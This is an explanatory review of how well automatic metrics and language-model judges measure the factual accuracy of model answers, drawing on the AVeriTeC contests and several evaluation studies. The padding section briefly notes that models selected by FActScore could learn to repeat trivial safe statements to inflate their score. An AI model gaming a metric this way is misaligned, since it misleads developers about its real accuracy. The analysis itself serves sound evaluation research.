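| System | Old score | New score | Rated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTU AIC | 0.41 | 0.33 | 3.6 |
| HUMANE | 0.45 | 0.27 | 2.9 |
| Yellow Flash | 0.16 | 0.25 | 2.9 |
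| FZIGOT | 0.46 | 0.24 | 2.9 |
| EFC | 0.49 | 0.20 | 2.7 |
| Checkmate | 0.38 | 0.20 | 2.1 |
| Baseline | 0.50 | 0.20 | – |

The old score would have put the baseline first and the winner fifth. The raters, like the new score, put CTU AIC first, and they ranked the six teams in the same order apart from ties. This agreement is encouraging, but six teams are too few to make it conclusive. The result surprised the winners, who write in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) that the old scores had given no hint of it.

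Systems' average score on numerical claims also fell, from 0.29 in 2024 to 0.16 in 2025, while their average on claims about events or properties stayed about the same (0.29 and 0.30). The 2025 organisers think the switch of metric probably contributed, which would make sense because METEOR barely penalizes a wrong figure. The 2025 systems were also smaller, since the rules limited them to open models on a single graphics card, so the metric may not explain the whole drop.

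Not everyone has switched. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) still evaluates AVeriTeC evidence with the Hungarian version of the contest score.

### Images and written justifications in 2026

The 2026 contest used claims that combine text with an image. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, again scored evidence by fact recall, with a cut-off of 0.3. They used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, as the scorer instead of the closed Gemini so that others could reproduce the scores. If a piece of evidence included an image, the scorer first compared the texts. If the texts matched, it rated the similarity of the images from 0 to 10, and a rating below 8 cancelled the match.

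The scorer agreed with people less than in 2025. Its scores correlated with human coverage ratings at 0.31, while two human raters of the same evidence correlated at 0.50. By team, the scorer's correlation ranged from 0.58 for REVEAL to 0.06 for the winner, HUMANE. HUMANE submitted only text, while some of the reference evidence included images. The raters often considered the text sufficient, but the metric also required the image. Without HUMANE's entries, the overall correlation rises only to 0.37, so the missing images explain at most part of the weak agreement.

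The format of the text may also have affected the scores. CTU AIC still submitted questions and answers, as in the earlier contests, while the 2026 references were plain statements. The team's paper, *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026), suggests that this mismatch partly explains the team's low evidence score. The human ratings fit that explanation, since raters gave CTU AIC's evidence higher coverage than that of a rival team, ADA-AGGR (3.84 against 3.5), even though it scored well below ADA-AGGR's on fact recall (0.33 against 0.46). Format apparently affected the fact recall score, although splitting texts into facts should make it irrelevant.

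Entrants in 2026 also had to write a justification for each verdict. The organisers scored these by matching their facts against a human-written reference, since an earlier study had found ROUGE too rigid for open-ended text. HUMANE came first with 0.56, and the baseline scored 0.13. Cao and colleagues defend fact matching by citing Ev2R's strong agreement with human judgements, but the published correlations for Ev2R's fact matching are mostly between 0.1 and 0.4, and they are based on ratings of evidence. The 2026 raters also judged only evidence, so the contest has not yet tested whether fact matching works on justifications.

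## 900 labelled answers: METEOR and language-model judges against human labels

Raters in the AVeriTeC contests judged qualities such as relevance and coverage, but not whether the evidence was true. The most direct test of METEOR here is an October 2026 study by Valjakka and colleagues, which compared METEOR, other metrics and seven language-model judges with human labels for factual correctness.

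The texts are answers to questions, not explanations. The 300 questions came from three public datasets: TriviaQA (quiz questions), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite a common misconception). Three small open models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, each answered every question, producing 900 answers.

The test is still relevant to explanations because METEOR uses the same formula for answers and explanations, and because the models usually added details to the answer. A sample of 138 accurate answers averaged 48 words. The main difference is that many of the test's references are just a name or a phrase, while a reference explanation is usually at least a sentence.

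One person labelled all 900 answers, and a second independently labelled 300 of them, with a kappa of 0.81 for their agreement. Both compared each answer with the reference and consulted outside sources when the reference didn't settle a claim. The first person, whose labels served as the standard, marked 401 answers as inaccurate and 499 as accurate.

### Two definitions of a wrong answer

Valjakka and colleagues define reference faithfulness and factual correctness formally. For an answer a and a reference R, a value of 1 means that the answer fails:

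- y_faith(a, R) = 1 if a contains at least one claim that R does not support, and 0 otherwise
- y_fact(a, R) = 1 if a contains at least one claim that R contradicts, or at least one specific, checkable claim that is false, and 0 otherwise

A reference can fail to support a claim without contradicting it. One question in the study asks which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference is "Melbourne". Four possible answers show where the definitions differ:

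| Answer | y_faith | y_fact |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | 0 | 0 |
| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria | 1 | 0 |
| Melbourne, the capital of Tasmania | 1 | 1 |
| Sydney | 1 | 1 |

The definitions disagree only about the answer that mentions Victoria, which is correct and adds a true detail missing from the reference.

In *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) had people classify about 3,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 8B to school and university questions. Among the correct answers, 552 added valid information and only 29 added invented information. Treating every addition as an error would therefore be wrong for 95 percent of the correct answers with additions.

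An answer can be factually correct in this sense without being useful. "I am not sure" counts as accurate because it makes no false claim, but METEOR would score it at about zero. Some of the mismatches between METEOR and the human labels may therefore come from answers that are unhelpful rather than false.

### METEOR's agreement with the labels

The human labels are yes or no, while METEOR gives a number, so the researchers needed a cut-off below which an answer counts as inaccurate. For each answering model, they tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one with the highest kappa. This gives METEOR its best possible result on these answers, but the result is optimistic because the researchers used the same labels to choose the cut-off and to test it.

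They therefore also used cross-validation. They divided the answers into three parts, chose the cut-off on two and applied it to the third, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The kappas below are averages over the three answering models:

| Metric | Best possible cut-off | Cross-validated cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.433 | 0.404 |
| BERTScore | 0.429 | 0.399 |
| METEOR | 0.405 | 0.361 |
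| Entailment model | 0.330 | – |

METEOR, ROUGE-L and BERTScore performed too similarly to rank with confidence from 900 answers. With the cross-validated cut-offs, METEOR accepted 176 of the 401 inaccurate answers and rejected 107 of the 499 accurate ones. It matched the human label for 69 percent of the answers, while the two human labellers agreed with each other on 90 percent.

Even a kappa of 0.4 may overstate how well METEOR judges individual answers. People marked 72 percent of the HotpotQA answers as inaccurate, compared with about 30 percent for each of the other datasets. Labelling every HotpotQA answer inaccurate and every other answer accurate, without reading any of them, would give a kappa of 0.39, about the same as METEOR's. Valjakka and colleagues don't report METEOR's kappa within each dataset, so it's unclear how much of its agreement with people comes from differences between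 datasets.

METEOR may also do poorly here because of its formula. When the reference is a single word, at most one word can match, so the word-order penalty is always the full 0.5. An answer of c words scores 5 / (c + 9) if it includes the reference word and zero if it doesn't, unless another word matches by stem or synonym.

One model's answer to the Yarra question was a 19-word sentence that also identified Melbourne as the capital of Victoria. Its METEOR score is 5/28, or 0.18. Changing "Victoria" to "Tasmania" makes the answer false but leaves the score unchanged. When the reference is a single word, such as "Melbourne", an answer passes the best cut-off for Llama's answers, 0.13, if it contains that word and is no longer than 29 words, and fails otherwise.

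### Cut-offs chosen without human labels

Most researchers have no human labels for choosing a cut-off. Several papers on detecting false answers use a ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.3 or 0.5, but the best values in this study were between 0.03 and 0.07. With a one-word reference, a cut-off of 0.3 rejects every answer longer than five words, even if it is correct.

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, tested the 0.3 cut-off on 200 of Mistral 7B's answers. Only 40 percent of the answers that ROUGE-L rejected were wrong. ROUGE-L's agreement with human labels was 0.14, compared with 0.72 for GPT-4o mini as a judge. The sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so ROUGE-L would probably do better on a random sample.

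Bad labels can also make methods for detecting false answers look better than they are. One such method measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. On Mistral's answers to one dataset, it scored 0.85 when Janiak and colleagues used ROUGE-L to decide which answers were wrong, but only 0.58 when they used the language-model judge. Guessing would score 0.5.

### How METEOR reverses a comparison of models

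METEOR had similar kappas for all three answering models, between 0.38 and 0.42, but its errors did not all go in the same direction. It mostly missed inaccurate answers from Llama and Mistral, and mostly rejected accurate ones from Gemma. The table uses the best cut-off for each model. The last two columns show the share of answers marked as inaccurate by people and by METEOR:

| Answering model | Cut-off | Accurate answers rejected | Inaccurate answers missed | People | METEOR |
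|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.12 | 57 | 34 | 38.0% | 45.7% |
| Llama | 0.13 | 21 | 62 | 44.7% | 31.0% |
| Mistral | 0.09 | 21 | 68 | 51.0% | 35.3% |

Gemma was the most accurate model according to the human labels but the least accurate according to METEOR. The cross-validated cut-offs also put Gemma last, marking 47.7 percent of its answers as inaccurate, compared with 32.0 percent for Mistral and 31.0 percent for Llama.

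METEOR would still disagree with people about whether Gemma or Llama is better if both models had the same cut-off, as they normally would when a developer compares them. At a shared cut-off of 0.12, METEOR would reject 45.7 percent of Gemma's answers. It would reject at most 31.0 percent of Llama's, because lowering Llama's cut-off to 0.12 can't increase the number of rejected answers. METEOR would therefore put Llama at least 14.7 percentage points ahead, whereas people put Gemma 6.7 points ahead. The published figures aren't enough to work out where Mistral would rank.

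### Language-model judges under two prompts

The seven judges saw the question, the reference and the answer. With the faithfulness prompt, they had to mark an answer as a hallucination if it contained any claim that the reference contradicted or didn't support, without using outside knowledge. With the correctness prompt, only contradictions and false specific details counted, and true additions were explicitly allowed. The kappas are again averages over the three answering models, and the last two columns count how many of the 499 accurate answers each judge rejected:

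| Judge | Kappa, faithfulness | Kappa, correctness | Rejected, faithfulness | Rejected, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.715 | 0.745 | 84 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.189 | 0.721 | 381 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.407 | 0.717 | 255 | 58 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 0.647 | 172 | 65 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.469 | 0.570 | 181 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.301 | 0.506 | 278 | 95 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.292 | 0.330 | 216 | 26 |

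With the correctness prompt, every judge except Llama did much better than METEOR. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found that evaluation with GPT-4 gave the best overall results in a test covering 37 language models.

With the faithfulness prompt, however, GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels less than METEOR did. It rejected 144 of Mistral's 147 accurate answers, for a kappa of 0.02. Under this prompt, it had to reject unsupported claims, and a reference of a few words supports very few claims, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.4 was a bad judge.

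Claude Opus 4.7 rejected far fewer accurate answers with the same prompt. A literal reading of the prompt should have led Claude to reject most true additions too, so its high kappa may come from reading the instructions more loosely. Valjakka and colleagues did not investigate why the two models differed. The correctness prompt nearly eliminates the gap between them, so testing only the faithfulness prompt could have made Claude seem far better at recognising false answers.

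The correctness prompt was not enough to make Llama a good judge. Llama rejected few accurate answers but missed 260 of the 401 inaccurate ones. It could follow the rule in simple cases, since all seven judges had passed a six-case test that included a correct answer with a true addition. Applying the rule to real answers also requires knowledge of whether the added details are true.

### Changing only the criterion

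The correctness prompt also took the judge through a series of yes-or-no questions, while the faithfulness prompt was short. To separate the two changes, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short correctness prompt and a step-by-step faithfulness prompt, and had GPT-5-mini label all 900 answers with each of the four versions. These are the kappas over all the answers:

| Criterion | Short prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
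|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Correctness | 0.714 | 0.739 |

Changing the criterion in the short prompt raised kappa by 0.305 and changed 30 percent of the labels. Adding the steps to the correctness prompt changed only 4 percent of the labels, and the small gain in kappa could be due to chance. Adding the steps to the faithfulness prompt lowered kappa, because the judge then rejected even more of the accurate answers.

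The short correctness prompt changes the criterion by allowing true information that the reference doesn't mention and by dropping the ban on outside knowledge. The experiment doesn't test these changes separately, but allowing additions would be of little use if the judge couldn't use outside knowledge to check whether they were true.

These gains are to be expected, because the human labels follow the same definition of correctness as the prompt. They don't make correctness the better criterion for every purpose. Someone reading a summary of a legal document, for example, may want it to be faithful to the document. Valjakka and colleagues have no human labels for faithfulness, so they can't tell how well the judges apply that criterion.

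They tested directly whether additions caused the rejections. They took 140 answers that both people had labelled as accurate and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, delete everything except the core answer without rewording it. People then checked the results and removed two failures, leaving 138 pairs. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini rejected 52.9 percent of the full answers but only 23.2 percent of the shortened ones. Additions therefore caused more than half of these rejections, but not all.

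Judges also agreed less with people about longer answers. With the correctness prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the human label on 4 to 5 percent of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18 to 19 percent of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Many explanations are at least that long, so a judge's kappa on short answers probably overstates how well it would agree with people about explanations. Longer answers may have been harder for people too. The kappa between the two annotators was 0.83 for complete answers and 0.75 for answers cut off by the length limit, although that difference could be due to chance.

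### The criterion in entailment models and fact-based metrics

The order of the two texts given to an entailment model affects which answers count as correct, much as a criterion stated in a prompt does. Valjakka and colleagues asked whether the reference implies the answer. The reference "Melbourne" doesn't imply that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria, so an answer that says this fails. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, their model rejected 468 of the 499 accurate answers, and its average kappa was 0.04. Reaching the 0.330 in the earlier table required lowering the cut-off to 0.01.

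Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, tested the opposite direction, whether the answer implies the reference. On 3,000 answers, their entailment model matched the human labels 83.6 percent of the time, the same as GPT-4o as a judge, while ROUGE-L matched them 28.6 percent of the time. Their model and data also differed from the other study's, so the direction may not explain the whole difference in results. Their human labels recorded only whether an answer matched the reference. Checking in this direction accepts additions to the reference whether they are true or false. For example, if the reference is "Melbourne", an answer that calls Melbourne the capital of Tasmania still implies it, so the answer would pass.

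Yotkova and colleagues combined both directions in a metric called CAP, which gives 85 percent of the weight to whether the reference implies the answer. They compared correct answers that contained valid extra information with correct answers that contained invented information. CAP scored the valid answer higher in 69 percent of pairs and METEOR did so in 36 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. METEOR doesn't measure whether additions are true, so its result probably reflects differences in length or wording between the two groups. But CAP ranked a complete answer with valid additions above an incomplete answer in only 16 percent of pairs, because the reference usually implies the incomplete answer but not the additions.

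A metric that splits texts into facts can still measure faithfulness to a reference rather than factual accuracy. The evaluation software Ragas has a metric called *Factual Correctness*, which uses a language model to split the answer and the reference into claims. It counts every claim in the answer that is missing from the reference as a false positive, even if the claim is true, so its precision mode measures faithfulness to the reference.

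Suppose a perfect scorer model finds two facts in the 19-word answer: the Yarra flows through Melbourne, and Melbourne is the capital of Victoria. These are the scores for the original answer and for the version with Tasmania:

| Metric | Victoria (true) | Tasmania (false) |
|---|---|---|
| METEOR | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Fact precision against the reference, as in Ragas | 50% | 50% |
| Fact recall against the reference, as in the 2025 AVeriTeC contest | 100% | 100% |
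| Fact precision against Wikipedia, as in FActScore | 100% | 50% |

Precision against the reference penalizes both additions, while recall ignores them. Only the check against Wikipedia distinguishes the true answer from the false one, because Wikipedia covers the capitals of Australian states. FActScore therefore also measures faithfulness to a reference, but the reference is much longer.

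## Corrupted and padded answers: testing the fact-based metrics themselves

Researchers can test a metric without human labels by adding errors to a correct text, as with the reversed evidence in *MedMeta*. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to compare fact-based metrics with language-model judges. It extends a 2025 French workshop paper that has the same experiments.

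### Five levels of error

The researchers started with 100 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a correct answer of 250 to 700 characters, typically from Wikipedia. They produced five versions of each answer:

1. A language model rewords the correct answer. This is level 0.
2. A grammar program marks details such as dates, names and quantities, and skips any that share a word with the question.
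3. A language model ranks the marked details by importance, and the program keeps the top 80 percent or so.
4. The program divides these into four groups, each with a mix of important and minor details.
5. A language model replaces one group at a time with plausible but wrong details. Each level keeps the errors of the level before.

One question is who the United States won its independence from. The last column gives the METEOR score of each version on exact matches, with level 0 as the reference:

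| Level | Main errors added | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1.00 |
| 1 | Declaration adopted on August 5, not July 4 | 0.97 |
| 2 | Year is 1781, not 1776 | 0.92 |
| 3 | July Fourth is an unofficial event, not a federal holiday | 0.85 |
| 4 | Colonies escaped Spanish rule, not British | 0.82 |

Responses at levels 1 to 3 still answer the question correctly, since they all mention British rule. The level therefore shows how many details are wrong, not how badly the response fails to answer the question.

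To check the corruptions, an expert wrote their own versions for 20 of the questions. Two evaluators compared the expert's version of each level with the model's, without knowing which was which. They could prefer one, accept both or reject both. Of the 80 pairs that remained without level 0, there were 59 in which each evaluator either preferred the model's version or accepted both versions.

The evaluators gave the same verdict on only 41 of the 80 pairs. Chance alone would produce about 36, so kappa is 0.11. But in 34 of the 39 disagreements, one evaluator accepted both versions and the other preferred one, so they weren't disagreeing about which facts were wrong. The low kappa weakens the claim that the model's corruptions are as good as an expert's. It matters less for the order of the levels, which mostly follows from how the errors accumulate.

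### Ragas against direct judges

The main fact-based metric in the test was Factual Correctness from Ragas, which reports F1 by default. In the Ragas example, the answer is that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and the reference adds that it is 1,000 feet tall. Precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.67.

Gharsallah and colleagues also built a cheaper variant, in which an open language model splits the texts into facts and a DeBERTa entailment model checks them. They compared both methods with six open models that were given the reference and graded each answer from 1 to 5. Scores should fall as the level of error rises, so a good metric has a correlation near -1 with that level. Kendall's tau, another measure of correlation, depends only on whether the scores put the levels in the right order.

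| Method | Language model | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas | GPT-4o-mini | -0.87 | -0.95 |
| Splitting plus entailment model | Llama 3.3 70B | -0.83 | -0.94 |
| Splitting plus entailment model | Gemma 3 12B | -0.82 | -0.96 |
| Judge | Llama 3.3 70B | -0.74 | -0.86 |
| Judge | Phi-4 14B | -0.74 | -0.81 |
| Judge | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | -0.71 | -0.76 |
| Judge | Gemma 3 4B | -0.63 | -0.79 |
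| Judge | Qwen2.5 7B | -0.63 | -0.72 |
| Judge | Prometheus 2 7B | -0.62 | -0.70 |

The average Ragas score fell steadily from 1 at level 0 to about 0.2 at level 4. That is about right, because the program leaves roughly 20 percent of the marked details unchanged.

The test suits metrics that count facts, because the level is itself roughly a count of wrong facts. A judge that follows its instructions gives the lowest grade to any answer that is mostly wrong, so it may reach the bottom of its scale before level 4. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. GPT-4o-mini was never used as a judge, and none of the judges was as capable as the best ones in the study of 900 labelled answers. Llama 3.3 70B is the only model used both to judge answers and to split texts, and it did better when it only split them. The results are good evidence that fact-based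 metrics beat small open judges, but they don't show that these metrics beat today's best judges.

### Why the size of the scorer seemed not to matter

Gharsallah and colleagues conclude that the size of the language model has almost no effect on the fact-based method. Replacing Gemma 12B with the much larger Llama 70B changed the correlation only from -0.82 to -0.83. But in both versions the language model only split the texts, and the same entailment model checked the facts. The result suggests that a mid-sized model can split short answers well enough, but it doesn't show whether changing the checker would matter.

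Larger models did seem to be better judges, since the three with 4 to 7 billion parameters did worse than the three with 14 to 70 billion. On the AVeriTeC evidence, where one model both extracted and checked the facts, replacing GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 70B cut fact recall's correlation with verdict agreement by more than half.

Checking was also much easier in the corruption test. The reference contained the correct version of every altered detail, so the checker only had to detect mismatches, such as 1781 versus 1776. The test didn't require judging whether a true addition was acceptable or whether two different sets of evidence supported the same verdict. The answers were at most a paragraph long and ranged from fully correct to mostly wrong. Real explanations of the same question usually vary less in accuracy, which makes high correlations harder to reach.

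*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared five checkers on mistakes that models had made on their own, using 11 datasets in which people had labelled whether a source supports each claim. GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, an open model trained for this task, had nearly the same average accuracy (76.2 and 77.4 percent, with supported and unsupported claims weighted equally), but they often flagged different claims. On five of 14 datasets (the original 11, with one split into its four parts), fewer than half of the claims flagged by either model were flagged by both.

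Errors of this kind don't reliably cancel out when averaged. On one set of dialogue summaries, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the room for improvement by 12.3 percentage points, and a small MiniCheck model with the same accuracy overestimated it by 11.2. When a single unsupported claim was enough to fail a whole summary, the errors grew to 18.3 and 21.2 points.

The checkers were more reliable at ranking systems. GPT-4 Turbo was wrong on 26 percent of system pairs and Bespoke-MiniCheck on 20 percent, but in these cases they either found a significant difference where people's labels showed none or missed one that the labels did show. No checker rated the worse system significantly better.

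Godbole and Jia also found that the checkers partly depend on word overlap. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared the most word pairs with the source. They were also more likely to reject supported claims that used different wording. Fact-based metrics can therefore have a milder form of METEOR's weakness. The false copy in the vaccine example, with one word changed, is the kind of text these checkers often misjudge. Godbole and Jia advise testing a checker against human labels in each new subject area before relying on it.

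### ROUGE and METEOR on corrupted texts

Adding errors to test metrics is an older idea. Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, put one, two or three errors into correct summaries and scored them with ten metrics. Some errors replaced an entity, such as a name. Others changed something else, for example by making a statement negative. These are the results for one-sentence summaries of BBC articles:

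| Errors added | ROUGE-1, entity errors | ROUGE-1, other errors | BERTScore, other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.61 | 10.61 | 83.76 |
| 1 | 10.49 | 10.76 | 83.56 |
| 2 | 10.40 | 10.86 | 83.38 |
| 3 | 10.33 | 10.92 | 83.26 |

ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, and ROUGE-L both rose as the researchers added errors that didn't involve entities. They also rose slightly on longer news summaries, but fell, as they should, on summaries of conversations.

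The scores probably rose because the metrics compared each summary with the whole article. Negating a sentence adds a word such as "not", which the article probably also contains, so the overlap grows. The changes are tiny, and the published correlation of 0.98 between errors and ROUGE-1 rests on only three averages. Still, a metric of accuracy shouldn't rise at all when errors are added. BERTScore fell, but by only half a point, whereas replacing the summary with one of a different article lowered it by 3.7 points.

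Neither Gabriel and colleagues nor Gharsallah and colleagues tested METEOR. It would probably do well at ranking five versions of the same answer with increasing numbers of errors, because each new error replaces words that used to match the reference. It ranks the versions in the independence-day example correctly. But the version with Spanish rule and the wrong year still scores 0.82, while a correct 17-word answer could score at most 0.24 against the same 76-word reference. If METEOR were used to compare answers from different models, differences in wording would affect the scores much more than errors would.

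Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) tested METEOR and 24 other metrics on simpler corruptions in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*. They applied 34 kinds of change to texts from six tasks, including translation and summarisation. They then asked 15 people how much each change altered the meaning and compared the answers with the drops in the metrics' scores. For several kinds of change, the score drops did not match people's judgements.

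METEOR can give a false sentence a high score when most of its words match the reference. Changing "Cameron is the director of Titanic" to "Kate is the director of Titanic" lowers the score by about 0.17. Changing "It will rain on Monday" to "It will not rain on Monday" reverses the meaning but lowers the score by only about 0.05, because every word of the reference still has a match. *RoMe* (2022), which proposes another metric, reports that word-overlap metrics such as BLEU and METEOR do especially badly when one entity replaces another, as when "the population of Germany" becomes "the population of England".

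*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) provides the best evidence on real errors. It reports factual-error labels for every sentence of 2,250 summaries written by older models, and 60 percent of the summaries contained at least one error. After removing differences between models and datasets, METEOR's correlation with these labels was 0.14, which is statistically significant but very weak. ROUGE did about the same. The precision half of BERTScore reached 0.27, and FactCC, an early entailment model built to detect factual errors, reached 0.20.

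### Padding that raises the score

A metric that responds to errors can still be easy to manipulate. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) looked for word pairs that were common in high-scoring summaries and used them to build the phrase "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence stating that the summary follows from the document. Neither the phrase nor the sentence contains information about the subject.

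Adding a phrase such as "The document discusses" to a summary raised the scores of SummaC-Conv (an entailment method), UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by 0.10 to 0.15 on average. Correcting a real error raised scores by a similar amount. In one example, chosen because it was extreme, MiniCheck gave a false claim about water having a "structural memory" a score of 0.005. Adding "The document discusses" to the end raised the score to 0.49, just below the usual cut-off of 0.5.

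Padding barely changed the scores given by GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, but the model sometimes relied on what it had learned in training instead of the document. Ramprasad and Wallace tested it on Wikipedia articles altered to include false claims. In 3.1 percent of cases, it scored a true summary that contradicted the altered article above a false summary that matched it. With the genuine articles, it scored the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2 percent of cases. This weakness would rarely affect an ordinary explanation, but it could matter when the source is newer than the model.

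Ramprasad and Wallace didn't test FActScore or Ragas. An empty phrase shouldn't affect either metric much if the scorer model extracts no fact from it, but trivial facts can raise factual precision. *Core* (2024) describes a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and gets a perfect score. Adding this sentence ten times to a biography with ten facts, five of them supported, could raise its precision from 50 to 75 percent.

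Removing duplicate facts before scoring would prevent this. Duplicates seem to matter little in ordinary texts. *DnDScore* (2024) reports that removing them changed FActScore by less than two percent for most methods of splitting text into facts, and by almost four percent for one. Repetition is a greater risk when developers train or select models by their FActScore, because the model can then learn to repeat safe statements. Trivial additions are less likely to raise the score on a metric such as Ragas, which requires support from a short reference.

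Harmless changes can lower scores too. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested six metrics by rewriting summaries of stories, court judgments and scientific papers in seven ways that should preserve the summaries' accuracy. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's scores changed least, but it was less reliable when a statement was reworded as an equivalent negative one, especially in the legal texts. Ramprasad and Wallace give the example of replacing "mistakenly believed" the test was on a certain day with "did not realize" it wasn't.

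### True events in a false order

Some texts are false even though each fact in them is true when checked separately. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark of such texts. In the paper's example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy later spends an evening out with John. The false version puts the evening with John first, which makes it look like the cause of the violence.

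Zheng and colleagues started with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a new story in which the events happened in the shuffled order. The false stories had four levels of difficulty, from the easiest, with 80 to 90 percent of all pairs of events in the wrong order, to the hardest, with only 5 to 15 percent. People checked 200 false stories and found that the meaning had changed in at least 96 percent at every level.

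A good metric should score the true version higher. The table gives the percent chance that a randomly chosen true text outscores a false one, averaged over the four levels. A metric that guessed at random would get 50.

| Method | True text scores higher |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, judging the whole text | 64.2 |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.6 |
| SummaC-Conv, sentence by sentence | 55.9 |
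| ROUGE-L | 54.1 |
| FActScore, with GPT-4o-mini | 50.5 |

FActScore did no better than guessing, although the same model did clearly better when it read the whole story. Splitting the text removed information the model needed. This is a more systematic version of the problem with the sentence about Tokyo and Mount Fuji.

Even the judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored only 58.6 on the hardest level. It had also written the false stories, so its result may not carry over to texts by other models. The comparison didn't include METEOR, but METEOR's word-order penalty would stay small because reordering keeps most of the words and leaves whole runs of them intact.

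Zheng and colleagues propose a fix called DoveScore, which checks the order of events as well as each fact. They report that it beats earlier fact-by-fact methods by more than 8 percent. If that means percentage points, DoveScore is roughly level with the direct judge. Beyond individual facts, it checks only the order of events, so it could still miss a bad inference drawn from correctly ordered facts.

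### What a fact-based score costs

METEOR needs no language model and takes almost no compute, while fact-based metrics need many model calls. According to *MiniCheck* (2024), the biographies used for FActScore contain 26 to 41 facts in 110 to 150 words. Checking each fact against each of five passages separately takes 130 to 205 calls per biography. A scorer that reads all five passages at once needs 26 to 41, plus the calls for extracting the facts.

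MiniCheck is a family of small models built to make this cheaper. Its developers used GPT-4 to write training examples in which a claim is true only if the model combines information from several sentences. They then tested the models on about 13,000 claims that people had labelled. The costs are from 2024:

| Checker | Accuracy (%) | Cost for about 13,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, after splitting the claims | 75.6 | $212 |
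| GPT-4 | 75.3 | $107 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 (770 million parameters) | 74.7 | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1 | $165 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.6 | $4.75 |

At these prices, checking 35 facts costs about 29 cents with GPT-4 and less than a tenth of a cent with MiniCheck. Splitting each sentence into facts doubled GPT-4's cost but hardly changed its accuracy, and it lowered MiniCheck's accuracy by 1.4 points. Splitting is therefore not always worth the money just to check whether a sentence is fully supported, but it still helps to find which detail is wrong and to give partial credit.

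MiniCheck is cheap, but as described above, padding can raise its scores and equivalent negations can lower them. It also needs a source document to check against. A sensible compromise is to use MiniCheck for large comparisons and have people or a stronger model examine a sample, especially if developers know which metric will score their systems.

### Keeping scores comparable

If a company changes or withdraws a model it hosts, the scores may change even though the explanations haven't. OpenAI, for example, plans to withdraw GPT-4o-mini, the scorer in the Ragas test. Researchers can store an open model such as MiniCheck and run the same version years later. Godbole and Jia's results show that one checker can't safely replace another just because their overall accuracy is similar, so anyone who has to switch should compare both with human labels.

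The settings also have to stay the same. Ragas lets users choose how finely to split sentences and how many details to keep, and both choices can change the score, as they did for the sentence about Charles Babbage.

Another risk, which Gharsallah and colleagues mention but don't measure, is that the scorer and the model that wrote the explanation make the same mistakes. If both learned the same myth about a medicine, a scorer working without a source document will probably accept it. A source document can help the scorer catch the error, but the experiment with altered Wikipedia articles shows that what a model learned in training can sometimes override the source. Using a scorer from a different developer may help, though models trained on much of the same web text can still share errors. Human labels on a sample of the explanations are a more direct way to find these errors.
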